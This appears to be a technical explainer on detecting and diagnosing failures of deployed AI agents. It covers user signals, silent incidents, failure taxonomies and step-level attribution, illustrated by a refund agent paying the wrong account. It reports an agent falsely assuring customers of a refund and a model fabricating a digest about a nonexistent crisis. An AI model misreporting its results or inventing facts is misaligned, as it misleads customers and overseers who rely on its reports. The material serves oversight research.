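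A low rating does not show why the user was dissatisfied. A customer who gives one star after requesting a refund may have hit a timeout, disliked the refund policy or already been annoyed about the product. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers unclear requests and refusals as further reasons for negative feedback.

Short follow-up questions can narrow this down. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of 16 people, users mostly nudged the chatbot along or gave up, and some had not known that they could give feedback. The study compares their habits with research on education, where good feedback refers to a goal and is specific enough to act on. Applied to refunds, that suggests questions like these:

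| Question | What the answer helps to separate |
|---|---|
| What did you want to happen? | A misunderstood request from a badly executed one |
| What happened instead: nothing, a refusal, a wrong amount or something else? | Timeouts, policy decisions and payment errors |
| Did you have to repeat or correct anything? | Lost information from information the customer never gave |
| Three days later: has the money reached your account? | A real refund from a false claim of success |

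Nobody has tested this list. The last question is the only one likely to reveal version B's failures, and it works only if the shop also sends it to satisfied customers.

### Corrections, interruptions and abandoned sessions

Users' behaviour provides many more signals than their ratings. In the 40,000 sessions with 65 dislikes, *UXBench* counted 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of each developer's next message, and found a positive or negative mood in about 8% of turns. The classification matched human labels in 75% of a test sample. At first the model often misclassified pasted error logs as anger, so the researchers had to separate the logs from what the developer had written.

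Users of coding agents object especially often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in about half of all turns, mostly by correcting it, rejecting a result or reporting a failure after the agent had finished. This does not mean the agent failed half the time. A language model that rated whole sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100, and many of the developers were particular about details.

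An operator could see interruptions rise because its users have gained experience, even if the agent has not changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step rose from about 20% to over 40%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every action and instead step in when something needs attention.

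The reasons for interrupting also vary. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections and 17% to slow, hanging or excessive work. But by its classification, in 7% the user had already received enough help, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people also sometimes take over to prevent a mistake they fear, especially one they could not undo.

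One way to combine such signals is to weight them. *TRACE* (2026) multiplies the weight w of each signal s by the detector's confidence and keeps the highest result:

c = max (wₛ × confₛ)

A session goes on to diagnosis if its score, the highest product of weight and confidence among its signals, is at least 0.7. A strong indirect signal with weight 0.8 and confidence 0.9 scores 0.72 and passes. Signals with weight 0.5 can never pass, even when there are several, because their scores are not added together. A customer who shows only mild signs of trouble at every step would therefore go unnoticed. Thumbs down, tool failures and abandoned sessions always pass.

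That treatment of abandonment is debatable, since a user may leave because the job is done. Abandonment can also help identify why an agent failed. In the shopping benchmark *RealWorldShop* (2026), agents scored 0.23 for keeping track of what the customer had said in sessions that ended early, and 0.98 in the others. Their score for asking useful questions was only slightly lower in the sessions that ended early. Abandoned sessions can also be missing from the data. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if developers had abandoned 20% of all sessions and these counted as zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

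Users often don't react when an AI fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found failures in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no later turn in which to complain. In longer conversations, users gave no overt sign in 50% of the failures. These were chats, not agent runs, and newer models fail much less often on the same requests.

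### Handovers, repeat contacts and complaints

A handover from an agent to staff is a sign of a problem, and the type of handover helps identify it. In the Taobao experiment, workers supervised 11,069 chats handled by the agent. A monitoring program passed 44.1% to a worker because the request exceeded the agent's abilities and 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers took over another 12.3% on their own initiative, and the agent finished the remaining 35.0% alone.

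The handovers for frustration tended to come late in the chat. Compared with similar chats handled entirely by people, they led to a repeat-contact rate 6 percentage points higher and ratings 0.928 points lower. Handovers for technical reasons came earlier and were not clearly worse on either measure. A sensible handover may be what the shop wants, so counting every handover as a failure would penalise an agent for passing on chats it can't handle. Version B's wrong payments would not trigger a handover, because neither the agent nor the customer notices a problem during the chat.

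Repeat contacts can reveal failures that everyone missed at the time, but they are a noisy sign. In a set of Taobao chats, most of them handled by people, customers came back about the same issue within seven days 43% of the time. A shop therefore can't tell much from a reopened refund case until it compares the rate of reopened cases with the usual rate for similar cases.

Failures can take even longer to come to light through complaints. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a composite case from several companies in which a model's answers became longer and slowed the service. Nobody had set an alert for length, and the team noticed the problem three weeks later while reviewing old support tickets.

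### Wu's 22 silent incidents

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of silent failures in one running agent system. Wu runs a personal assistant on a single Mac. It connects language models from eight providers to WhatsApp and Discord, keeps a store of notes, and sends its owner regular digests. About 40 scheduled jobs do this work. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which are small automated tests of individual pieces of code, and 827 checks of its rules and settings.

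Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator stayed green. Wu left out crashes and other failures that announced themselves, so the study cannot show what share of all failures is silent. For each incident, Wu and the AI model Claude reconstructed the chain of causes, and they sorted the incidents by how the error had escaped notice:

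| Class | Incidents | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirks | 1, plus 6 smaller events | The code is right, but the computer or app behaves unexpectedly | A text tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled the monitoring script for seven days |
| B. Wrong design assumptions | 4 | Real files or inputs differ from what the code expects | A component searched for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
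| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | Software drops an error or strips out its cause | An exhausted usage quota reached the owner as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| D. Chained fabrication | 4 | Error text or unlabelled information enters a prompt, and the output contains invented facts | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
| E. Missed steps and blind spots | 8 | Someone skips an operational step, or a diagnostic tool fails unnoticed | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

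Class D is the most specific to language models. In the clearest case, a nightly job used a model to extract themes from about 290 notes in batches and then combine the results. A malformed character in one note cut a request short, and the server returned an error. The job's logging function wrote the error message to the same output channel that the script read for the model's results, so the script stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a theme. In the final step, the model received these error messages with an instruction to find connections, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models). The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

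Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. Here the trigger was the malformed character, and the amplifier was the logging function that mixed errors with results. A concealer is a missing safeguard whose absence keeps the failure hidden, and here it was presumably that nothing checked what the script had stored. Removing the malformed character would have left the system vulnerable to the next one. The most important repair added a single redirection symbol to send log messages to a separate channel. Wu traces every recurrence in the study to a repair that had dealt only with the trigger. For instance, two days after a missing import was fixed in one script, the same fault appeared in eight others.

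### How long the incidents lasted and who found them

The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest, the agent wrote "task complete" notes into a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which the surrounding software treated as a control file. The file's contents made the model reply with a fixed acknowledgement, which another component removed from outgoing messages. The owner received no replies for 13 hours, although each part worked as designed. In the longest, macOS blocked scheduled jobs from accessing a backup drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. Wu concludes that how long a fault went unnoticed depended on how far it was from anything that observed it, not on how complex the code was.

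A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none, but this is expected because a failure caught by a test never became a silent incident and so was not counted. The results show that a reader can find failures that thousands of tests miss, but the 70% is approximate and comes from one system with an unusually attentive operator, so the share could be very different in another system. The data also exclude failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may exceed 60 days.

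### The audit

Wu also examined whether the system's rule checks could have prevented the first 15 incidents. They would have fully caught none of them in advance and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks did not cover the relevant kind of problem. After checks were added for each incident, Wu rated the protection against a repeat as at least half effective in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu describes this as blocking 87% of regressions, but the figure is based on the operators' assessment rather than a count of repeat failures that the checks stopped.

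The zero is also less surprising than it looks, because the study included an incident only if the automated indicators had stayed green. Any incident that a check caught would have been excluded. The audit is better evidence that existing checks mostly cover known problems. Even those checks need testing. Wu broke a rule on purpose, saw the check still pass, and found that 67 checks had been running empty code for months.

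No independent coders repeated the classification, so it is unknown whether others would sort the incidents the same way. Claude helped build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Outsiders can check the dates and test counts against the public records, but the classes and audit ratings depend on the judgement of Wu and Claude, who ran the system.

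*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a broader sample, though not from deployed systems. It found 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks on two sets of security-related tasks.

### Reading the output at scale

Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output as a user would. This is harder for a company with many agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Readers may also defer to the agent. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts chose, 86% of the time, the option the agent had been assigned to favour. The options were all reasonable, so the trial did not measure how often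 analysts miss an agent's errors.

Language models can do some of the reading. Wu's system uses one to criticise the previous day's output. The model has found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also reported a cut-off message that did not exist. *Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) describes a prototype in which an agent writes a plan for what to watch after a software change, an ordinary program carries it out, and an agent investigates anything unusual. Congdon found this cleaner and much cheaper than having an agent watch continuously, but gives no detection rates.

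People can also read a random sample of traces. If the shop's staff read 50 refund traces a week and compare each receiving account with the customer record, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one of version B's wrong payments, since 1 − 0.93⁵⁰ is about 0.97. For a failure that affects one run in 1,000, the chance is about 5%.

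## Sorting failures into kinds

An employee who reads 50 refund traces a week soon has a page of notes such as "paid old account", "used outdated account number" and "lookup timed out". The shop cannot count these failures until it decides which notes describe the same problem. A failure taxonomy is a set of failure modes with definitions and rules for applying them.

### Building a taxonomy

Researchers usually start by reading failed runs and describing each failure in a few words, without fixed labels. They group similar descriptions and write a definition for each group. Several people then label the same cases independently, compare their answers, and revise the definitions that caused disagreement.

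Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) describe this process in detail in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They started with 397 failures reported in research papers. They merged labels that named the same mechanism, and split a label when its failures differed in cause, repair or the signal that revealed them. Under these rules, the shop would merge "paid old account" with "used outdated account number". It would split "refund failed" into timeouts and rejected payments, because a longer time limit fixes only the timeouts.

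Li and colleagues then tried the labels on 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. They added a type only when several records showed the same mechanism and no existing type covered it, and they relabelled the earlier records after every change. They stopped when a full pass found no more recurring gaps, which left 65 types in 16 families. They tested the finished scheme on 69 failures from 12 later papers, and 68 fitted an existing type. However, the scheme includes general labels for poorly documented cases, so a label can fit a failure without explaining much about it. In the GitHub set, 6.4% of failures had the general label for problems outside the agent.

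A team also has to decide what counts as one failure. Li and colleagues count each distinct fault, so one bug report can produce several records. *Aegis* (2025), which examined 142 failed traces, labels only the first subtask that failed and ignores errors that the agent corrected without affecting the outcome. The kettle refund contains a payment to the wrong account and then a false assurance to the customer. It could count as two failures under Li and colleagues' rule but only one under the rule in *Aegis*, so totals from the two studies are not comparable.

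### Measuring agreement with kappa

If two people label the same failures and often disagree, the counts depend on who did the labelling. The share of cases on which they agree is a poor measure, because people who use one label most of the time will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two employees review 200 failed runs and decide whether the agent or something outside it caused each failure. The first blames the agent in 150 runs and the second in 140. They agree on 180 runs, so observed agreement is 0.90. If they had labelled runs at random at the same rates, they would both have blamed the agent in 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of runs and both blamed something else in 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75.

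A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If observed agreement is 0.90 and chance agreement is 0.85, kappa is 0.33. Chance agreement can be this high when one failure mode dominates, so a team whose failures are nearly all timeouts may get a low kappa even if its staff label carefully.

In a pilot by Li and colleagues, agreement (kappa) was between 0.3 and 0.4, mostly because the boundaries between fine-grained labels were unclear. They rewrote the rules, and a second person later labelled 230 of the failures without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa then ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the label and the source. The main labeller agreed more closely with a language model (0.81 for failure types on GitHub) than with the second person (0.65). That may be partly because model suggestions had helped in proposing candidate labels.

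High agreement shows that people apply the definitions consistently, but they may still share a mistake or agree on a category that doesn't help anyone fix the failures.

### What the main schemes separate

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, the best-known scheme for classifying failures in systems where several agents work together. They derived it from 150 traces, with a kappa of 0.88 between expert labellers, and published a dataset of more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven frameworks. MAST sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. System design issues include disobeying the task specification and repeating steps. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Verification failures include stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

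Li and colleagues give each failure four separate labels:

- **Responsibility:** the agent, something outside it, or a mixture.
- **Type:** one of the 65 mechanisms, such as tool misuse.
- **Stage:** training, understanding the goal, planning, execution or the final response.
- **Capability:** perception, learning, reasoning, action, self-regulation or interaction.

Failure labels separate cause from stage and capability because one symptom can need different repairs. If a tool call fails because the agent invented an argument, the cause is the agent. If the request was valid but the service was down, the cause is external. If the service returned a malformed response and the agent didn't check it, the cause is "mixed". All three failures occur during execution and involve the same capability, so only the cause label distinguishes them.

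*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten failure modes by where they appear in the trace. Reasoning failures include missing an instruction or overlooking information from earlier in the run. Control-flow failures are stopping too early, continuing after the task is complete and repeating steps without reason. Action failures include calling a tool incorrectly and choosing an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning.

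Raj and colleagues (2026) sort faults by which two components they arose between, and on which side. *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), divides failures into those of understanding, approach, execution and infrastructure.

### One refund under five schemes

In the kettle refund, the lookup tool returned two dated accounts and the model paid the older one. The published definitions suggest these labels:

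| Scheme | Question it answers | Label | Repair the label suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | How did the agents' work break down? | Missing or incomplete verification | Compare the account with the customer record before paying |
| Li and colleagues | Who was responsible, what happened, when, and with which capability? | Agent; tool misuse; execution; action | Reject payment requests that name an outdated account |
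| Bi and colleagues | Where in the trace does the failure show? | Reasoning: overlooked context | Make the dates more prominent in the prompt |
| Raj and colleagues | Between which components, and on which side? | Lookup tool and model; model's side | Train the model to read the tool's result correctly |
| Sun and colleagues | What kind of mistake did the agent make? | Understanding: gap in domain knowledge | Add the rule "pay the newest account" to the prompt or training data |

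None of these repairs excludes the others, and the shop might make several. MAST is an awkward fit because only one agent is involved.

A different cause would change the labels. If the tool had returned the accounts without dates, Li and colleagues' "mixed" label would fit better, and the tool would need repair. If the harness had cut off the second account, Bi and colleagues' label would change to "insufficient context", and the harness would need repair.

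There is limited evidence that responsibility labels show where a repair belongs. Li and colleagues inspected 50 GitHub failures that involved actions during execution, and 17 had a visible fix. Of those 17, ten were external failures, and developers had fixed all of them outside the agent. The other seven were agent failures. Developers had fixed four in the agent itself and three through configuration, framework or documentation changes. Nobody has yet shown that teams using these labels repair agents better than teams that sort by symptom, and Li and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

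### Analysis cards

Labelling every failure by hand is slow, so Sun and colleagues used language models in two stages to sort the failed runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.7.

In the first stage, OpenAI's Codex read the interaction log, run data, event records and evaluation result for each failed run, and wrote an analysis card. The card has five parts:

1. A verdict and the most important problem.
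2. A plain description of the task.
3. What the agent did right.
4. What it did wrong, with confirmed errors separated from inferred causes.
5. The score, the likely criteria behind it and a confidence rating.

Every claim has to cite a particular file and field. A card for the kettle refund would cite span 3 for the two accounts and span 6 for the payment request. It would list "the model takes whichever account comes first" as an inference, because one run is not enough to confirm it.

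In the second stage, GPT-4o read each card and assigned a cause from the fixed list. Separating the stages lets a person check the cited evidence without reading the whole trace, and lets the shop reclassify old cards if its categories change. But the classifier has only the information on the card. Codex was also not allowed to read the full transcript, which kept costs down but could make it miss an important step.

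Wrong strategy accounted for 30% of the classified failures, gaps in domain knowledge for 25% and abandoned or incomplete work for 17%. The rest were output format errors (10%), implementation bugs (8%), fabrication (6%) and failures of graphical interfaces (4%). Sun and colleagues left timeouts out of these figures.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the large share of understanding and approach failures that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck. Their definitions don't support this well, because "wrong strategy" explicitly excludes mistakes that come from missing domain knowledge. The classifier also counted a mistake as a knowledge gap if a domain expert would have avoided it, which is a very broad test because an expert would avoid most mistakes, including many bugs. The definitions list interface failures under infrastructure, while the results count them under execution. The paper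 reports no comparison between these labels and human ones, so the percentages are best treated as a rough guide.

Other results give reason for caution about automatic labels. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several judge models received the same inputs and failure definitions but still disagreed on detailed labels. Bi and colleagues tested models on 303 traces with inserted failures. A plain LLM judge given the list of failure modes identified the correct one in only 18% to 21% of cases. Their own method, which uses a separate, narrow question for each mode before choosing the decisive failure, reached 42% to 46%. Those tests used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and newer models may do better. Finding the faulty step is a separate task that is also difficult.

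### Which failure modes are most frequent

The most frequent failure modes depend heavily on where the failures come from:

| Sample | Most frequent types |
|---|---|
| 1,196 failures from GitHub (Li and colleagues) | External tool or service failure, 26.3%; tool misuse, 14.9% |
| 397 failures from research papers (Li and colleagues) | Misinterpreted input, 8.6%; planning failure, 8.1% |
| Failed Claude Code runs on professional tasks (Sun and colleagues) | Wrong strategy, 30%; gap in domain knowledge, 25% |

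Li and colleagues used the same scheme for both samples, yet external tool failures made up 26.3% of the GitHub set and only 2.8% of the set from papers. One reason may be that bug trackers underrepresent silent failures, such as a poor plan that leaves no error message. Li and colleagues therefore warn against reading their percentages as rates in deployed systems. Bi and colleagues inserted the ten failure modes into their traces in roughly equal numbers, so those traces cannot show which modes are common either.

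In MAST's published breakdown of failures in multi-agent systems, misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% and disobeying the task specification for 11.8%. These figures also appear in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

A fault that is common in failed runs may not be what made them fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, "incorrect verification" appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed traces but also in 50% of successful ones. Labelling only the failures would have missed this, so the shop should label some successful refunds in the same way before it pays for a repair.

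### Adopting a general scheme or deriving one

A general scheme saves work because it comes with definitions that others have tested, and it lets a company compare its failures with published results. Independent schemes also overlap somewhat. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) merges more than 60 error categories from 27 papers into six clusters. The researchers take the similarity between existing schemes as support for their own, though they acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

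When Li and colleagues compared their types with MAST, however, they found that 63% of the GitHub failures had no MAST counterpart. When they inspected 50 failures individually, they judged that MAST could not express 78% of them. MAST makes finer distinctions than their types do about coordination between agents, but even there it does not suit every system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different owners and keep their information private. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, do not apply to these agents because the modes assume a shared process. Some new modes arise only when agents have separate owners or private information.

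Specialists may also need distinctions that a general scheme leaves out. In *CTBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in telecom networks, three experts independently labelled each failure in a fixed order of priority. One of their categories covers answers that identify roughly the right mechanism but blame the wrong device, interface or address, which could send an engineer to the wrong router. The shop could use a similar category for refunds that are correct except for the account.

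A sensible compromise is to borrow broad labels and write the detailed ones locally. The shop could take responsibility and stage from Li and colleagues, then add its own types, such as "outdated account" and "refund outside policy". The broad labels would let it compare its results with other studies, and its own types would be specific enough to assign to an engineer. For silent failures, it could add a separate label for how the error escaped notice, as in Wu's five classes. Practitioners seem to value separating labels in this way. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) separates fault types, symptoms and root causes, and several of the 145 practitioners consulted said that its categories matched the problems they met. Others wanted more on coordination between agents.

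### When the categories change

A taxonomy has to change as staff discover new failures, but changes can create false trends. Suppose the shop records seven "payment errors" per 100 refunds in January. In February it replaces that label with "wrong account" and "wrong amount", and moves rejected transfers to "tool errors". The agent makes the same mistakes, but staff now count four wrong accounts, one wrong amount and two extra tool errors, so payment errors seem to have fallen from seven to five. If the shop had fine-tuned its model in between, the training would appear to have worked.

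MAST itself changed in this way. An earlier version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four categories, and the later version has 14 modes, so a company that adopted the earlier one could not simply continue its old counts.

Relabelling the old failures, as Li and colleagues did after each change, solves the problem if the traces still exist. If the shop deletes message content after 30 days, it may no longer be able to tell which of January's payment errors were rejected transfers. The shop needs that evidence to split a broad category but not to merge narrow ones, which favours narrow labels from the start, provided that staff can apply them consistently.

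The shop can also store the taxonomy version with each label and, when the taxonomy changes, label one month's failures under both versions. A new LLM judge can shift the counts too, even if every definition stays the same. To detect this, the shop can keep a fixed set of human-labelled traces and run each new judge on it before using that judge's results.

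## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Failure attribution, also called root-cause attribution, is the search for the step where a mistake entered a run. A label such as "outdated account" describes the mistake but doesn't show where it entered.

### The decisive error

The standard definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, where they also introduced a benchmark called Who&When. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results if someone replaces a mistaken action at step t with a correct one and the agent continues from there. The steps whose correction rescues a failed run form a set:

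C(τ) = { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The decisive error is the earliest step in this set, t* = min C(τ). If several agents work together, the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

Here is a six-step version of the kettle refund, in which the harness ends the run if a payment fails:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 4417 | Kettle, 35.00 |
| 2 | Look up the customer's accounts | 2210 (added 2019), 7735 (added 2025) |
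| 3 | Save 2210 as the refund account | Saved |
| 4 | Check the customer's identity | Match |
| 5 | Enter the amount, 35.00 | Saved |
| 6 | Submit the refund | Error: account closed |

The error message appears at step 6, but submitting the refund was the right action at that point. The run would have succeeded if the agent had saved 7735 at step 3, so the decisive error is at step 3. An engineer who started from the error message would examine the payment service and find nothing wrong.

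A decisive error is always a step in the run, but a root cause can lie outside it. If the model saved 2210 because its training tickets contained outdated accounts, the tickets are the root cause and step 3 is where they first affected the run.

The definition works less well when a run contains two mistakes. Suppose the shop's rules tell the model to confirm the saved account with the customer at step 4, and the model skips this. Correcting either mistake would then prevent the failure. The definition selects step 3 only because it comes earlier, even though the missing confirmation may be easier to fix.

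Suppose instead that the model enters 3.50 at step 5, and would do so again in a rerun. If only step 3 is corrected, the customer receives 3.50, and if only step 5 is corrected, the payment goes to a closed account. Neither correction alone fixes the refund, so C(τ) is empty and the run has no decisive error, despite its two obvious mistakes.

Annotators do not always follow the definition either. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Who&When trace in which the agent recovered from the labelled error by switching to another tool. The run failed only because the agent later invented a file path. Bi and colleagues also found that Who&When generally marks the first mistake, even in traces with several plausible failure points. AgentRx labels the first failure from which the agent does not recover, so the two benchmarks can mark different steps in the same run.

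### Asking a language model to read the trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for an LLM judge to find the step:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole trace and names a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads the trace from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has just occurred. It stops at the first "yes".
- **Halving:** the judge decides which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats the question on that half until one step remains.

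For a run of 40 steps with 1,000 tokens each, reading everything at once takes 40,000 tokens. Halving takes just under 80,000, because each call covers half as much text as the one before. The step-by-step method rereads all the earlier steps at each call, as the agent's own model does, so it also takes 820,000 tokens unless it stops early.

A judge that reads the whole trace at once can miss a detail in a long trace and pick the step where the error shows up instead of the step that caused it. A judge that reads one step at a time has no access to later steps, so it may blame an early oddity that the agent goes on to correct. With halving, one wrong choice discards the half that contains the error. In the refund example, the error message at step 6 could easily lead the judge to choose steps 4 to 6.

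The first results were poor. On Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, the best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Accuracy fell as traces grew longer, and human annotators sometimes disagreed about the answer. The 53.5% is also less impressive than it looks because, as Bi and colleagues point out, one agent often takes most of the steps, so a judge can score well by naming the busiest one.

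Later models did better, but not consistently. Bi and colleagues repeated the first two methods with GPT-5.1, without showing it the correct solutions. On the 58 traces from hand-built systems, it found the exact step in 3% of cases when reading all at once and 24% when reading step by step. On the 126 traces from automatically generated systems, which are generally shorter, the figures were 21% and 25%. A small model trained to trace errors beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%, according to *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026).

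### Checking each step against constraints

A judge may do better if software first flags suspicious steps. AgentRx, a system by Barke and colleagues, does this by turning the agent's rules into constraints. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. For the refund, the guard might be "this step saves a refund account" and the assertion "it is the account added most recently".

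A language model writes some constraints from the tool descriptions and the company's policy, and others from what has happened in the run so far. Code checks the constraints on structured data, such as whether two numbers match, and a language model checks the rest. An LLM judge then receives the trace and a list of violations with evidence for each. It picks the step where the run went wrong, and can disregard violations that seem irrelevant.

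Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs that people had labelled, using GPT-5 as the judge. The table gives the share of runs in which it named the exact step:

| Setting | Median steps | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Traces from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
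| Cloud incident troubleshooting | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |

The constraints helped most in retail, the setting closest to the refund agent and one of those with a written policy. They made little difference in the troubleshooting and web tasks, which had no written policy. Troubleshooting scored high mainly because three-step traces are easy.

The judge alone cost $0.05 per trace. Adding constraints written all at once from the full trace raised the cost to $0.18, and the version in the table cost more because it writes new constraints at every step. That is still cheap compared with human labelling, which took 20 to 24 minutes per trace.

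The method can mislead the judge when a violation is real but only a consequence of the first mistake. In one web task, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that. The list of violations drew attention to a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, and the judge attributed the failure to the filter. The refund shop would have a different problem if its policy didn't specify which account to use, because the system would have no basis for writing the constraint that catches step 3.

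### Searching long traces

Most of these traces are short enough for a judge to read in full, but coding agents that work for hours produce records too large for that. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that judges of such records settle too early on a plausible answer. Their method, Continual Search, makes the judge keep searching.

The judge can open and search the files of a failed run. It first gives a diagnosis in the usual way. Over three further turns, the researchers tell it to challenge that diagnosis and examine evidence it hasn't yet read. As a control, they continue the session from the same first answer but only ask the judge to reconsider and verify its conclusion. If both versions improved equally, the gain would come from the extra turns rather than the instruction to search.

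They used five benchmarks, with median traces from 2,400 to 286,000 tokens. The longest is their own MegaRCA-Mix, which consists of 50 failed runs by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each cell in the last two columns gives the score after the first answer, after reconsidering and after searching:

| Benchmark | Runs | Median tokens | What the judge must find | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
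| MegaRCA-Mix | 50 | 286,000 | Type of the first consequential error | 0.356 / 0.569 / 0.569 | 0.471 / 0.479 / 0.608 |
| TRAIL | 148 | 100,000 | Place and type of every error | 0.143 / 0.170 / 0.207 | 0.133 / 0.135 / 0.152 |
| TELBench | 33 | 39,000 | Earliest harmful part of the trace | 0.182 / 0.212 / 0.242 | 0.091 / 0.091 / 0.152 |
| AgentRx | 29 | 7,200 | First unrecovered failure | 0.310 / 0.345 / 0.241 | 0.414 / 0.379 / 0.379 |
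| Who&When | 126 | 2,400 | Responsible agent and decisive error | 0.516 / 0.492 / 0.437 | 0.373 / 0.349 / 0.349 |

The main result is that Opus 4.8's F1 score on the 50 long runs rose from 0.471 to 0.608. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's findings that are right) with recall (the share of the true findings that it makes). Reconsidering alone raised the score only to 0.479, so the instruction to search seems to account for most of the improvement. By the fourth turn, the searching judge had opened 98.5% of the relevant kinds of file, compared with 75.6% for the control.

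GPT-5.5, however, improved just as much when it only reconsidered its first answer, so the evidence that searching helps on the longest runs comes from one model and 50 cases. Raj and colleagues repeated the Opus experiment three more times on TRAIL, and searching beat reconsidering every time, by 0.021 to 0.064 in weighted F1. They report no repeats for MegaRCA-Mix, where searching did not improve on the first answer in the longest third of runs.

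In one of their examples, an agent had to schedule an event, invite a friend and respond to the friend's reply. After reading only the trace, the judge concluded that the agent had stopped waiting too soon. The judge then read a configuration file and a console log, and found that the agent had waited for the full period but the test environment had never sent a reply. An operator who accepted the first diagnosis might have trained the model to fix a mistake it hadn't made.

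This kind of misdiagnosis was common. In its first turn, Opus recognised only 5% of the failures caused by defects in the benchmark itself, rising to 50% after a second turn.

The scores on TRAIL and TELBench are much lower, although the traces are shorter, because the tasks are harder. *TRAIL*, by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), requires the judge to find every error in a trace, and the accuracy in the table depends on getting both the location and the type right. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. TELBench comes from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) and covers agents that research a question online. The judge has to separate harmful claims from failed searches and tentative ideas that did no damage. That study improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points by tracking each claim the agent made and checking whether the trace supported it. Continual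 Search only raised Opus's score on TELBench from three correct answers out of 33 to five.

On the two benchmarks with short traces, further turns made the judges less accurate. On Who&When, GPT-5.5 fell from 65 correct answers out of 126 to 55. Raj and colleagues explain that the judge has already read nearly everything in its first turn, so asking it to challenge its answer adds pressure but no evidence. In the control, merely asking Opus to reconsider lowered its scores by the same amount, which supports this explanation. For an ordinary refund trace of a few thousand tokens, one careful reading is probably better than four.

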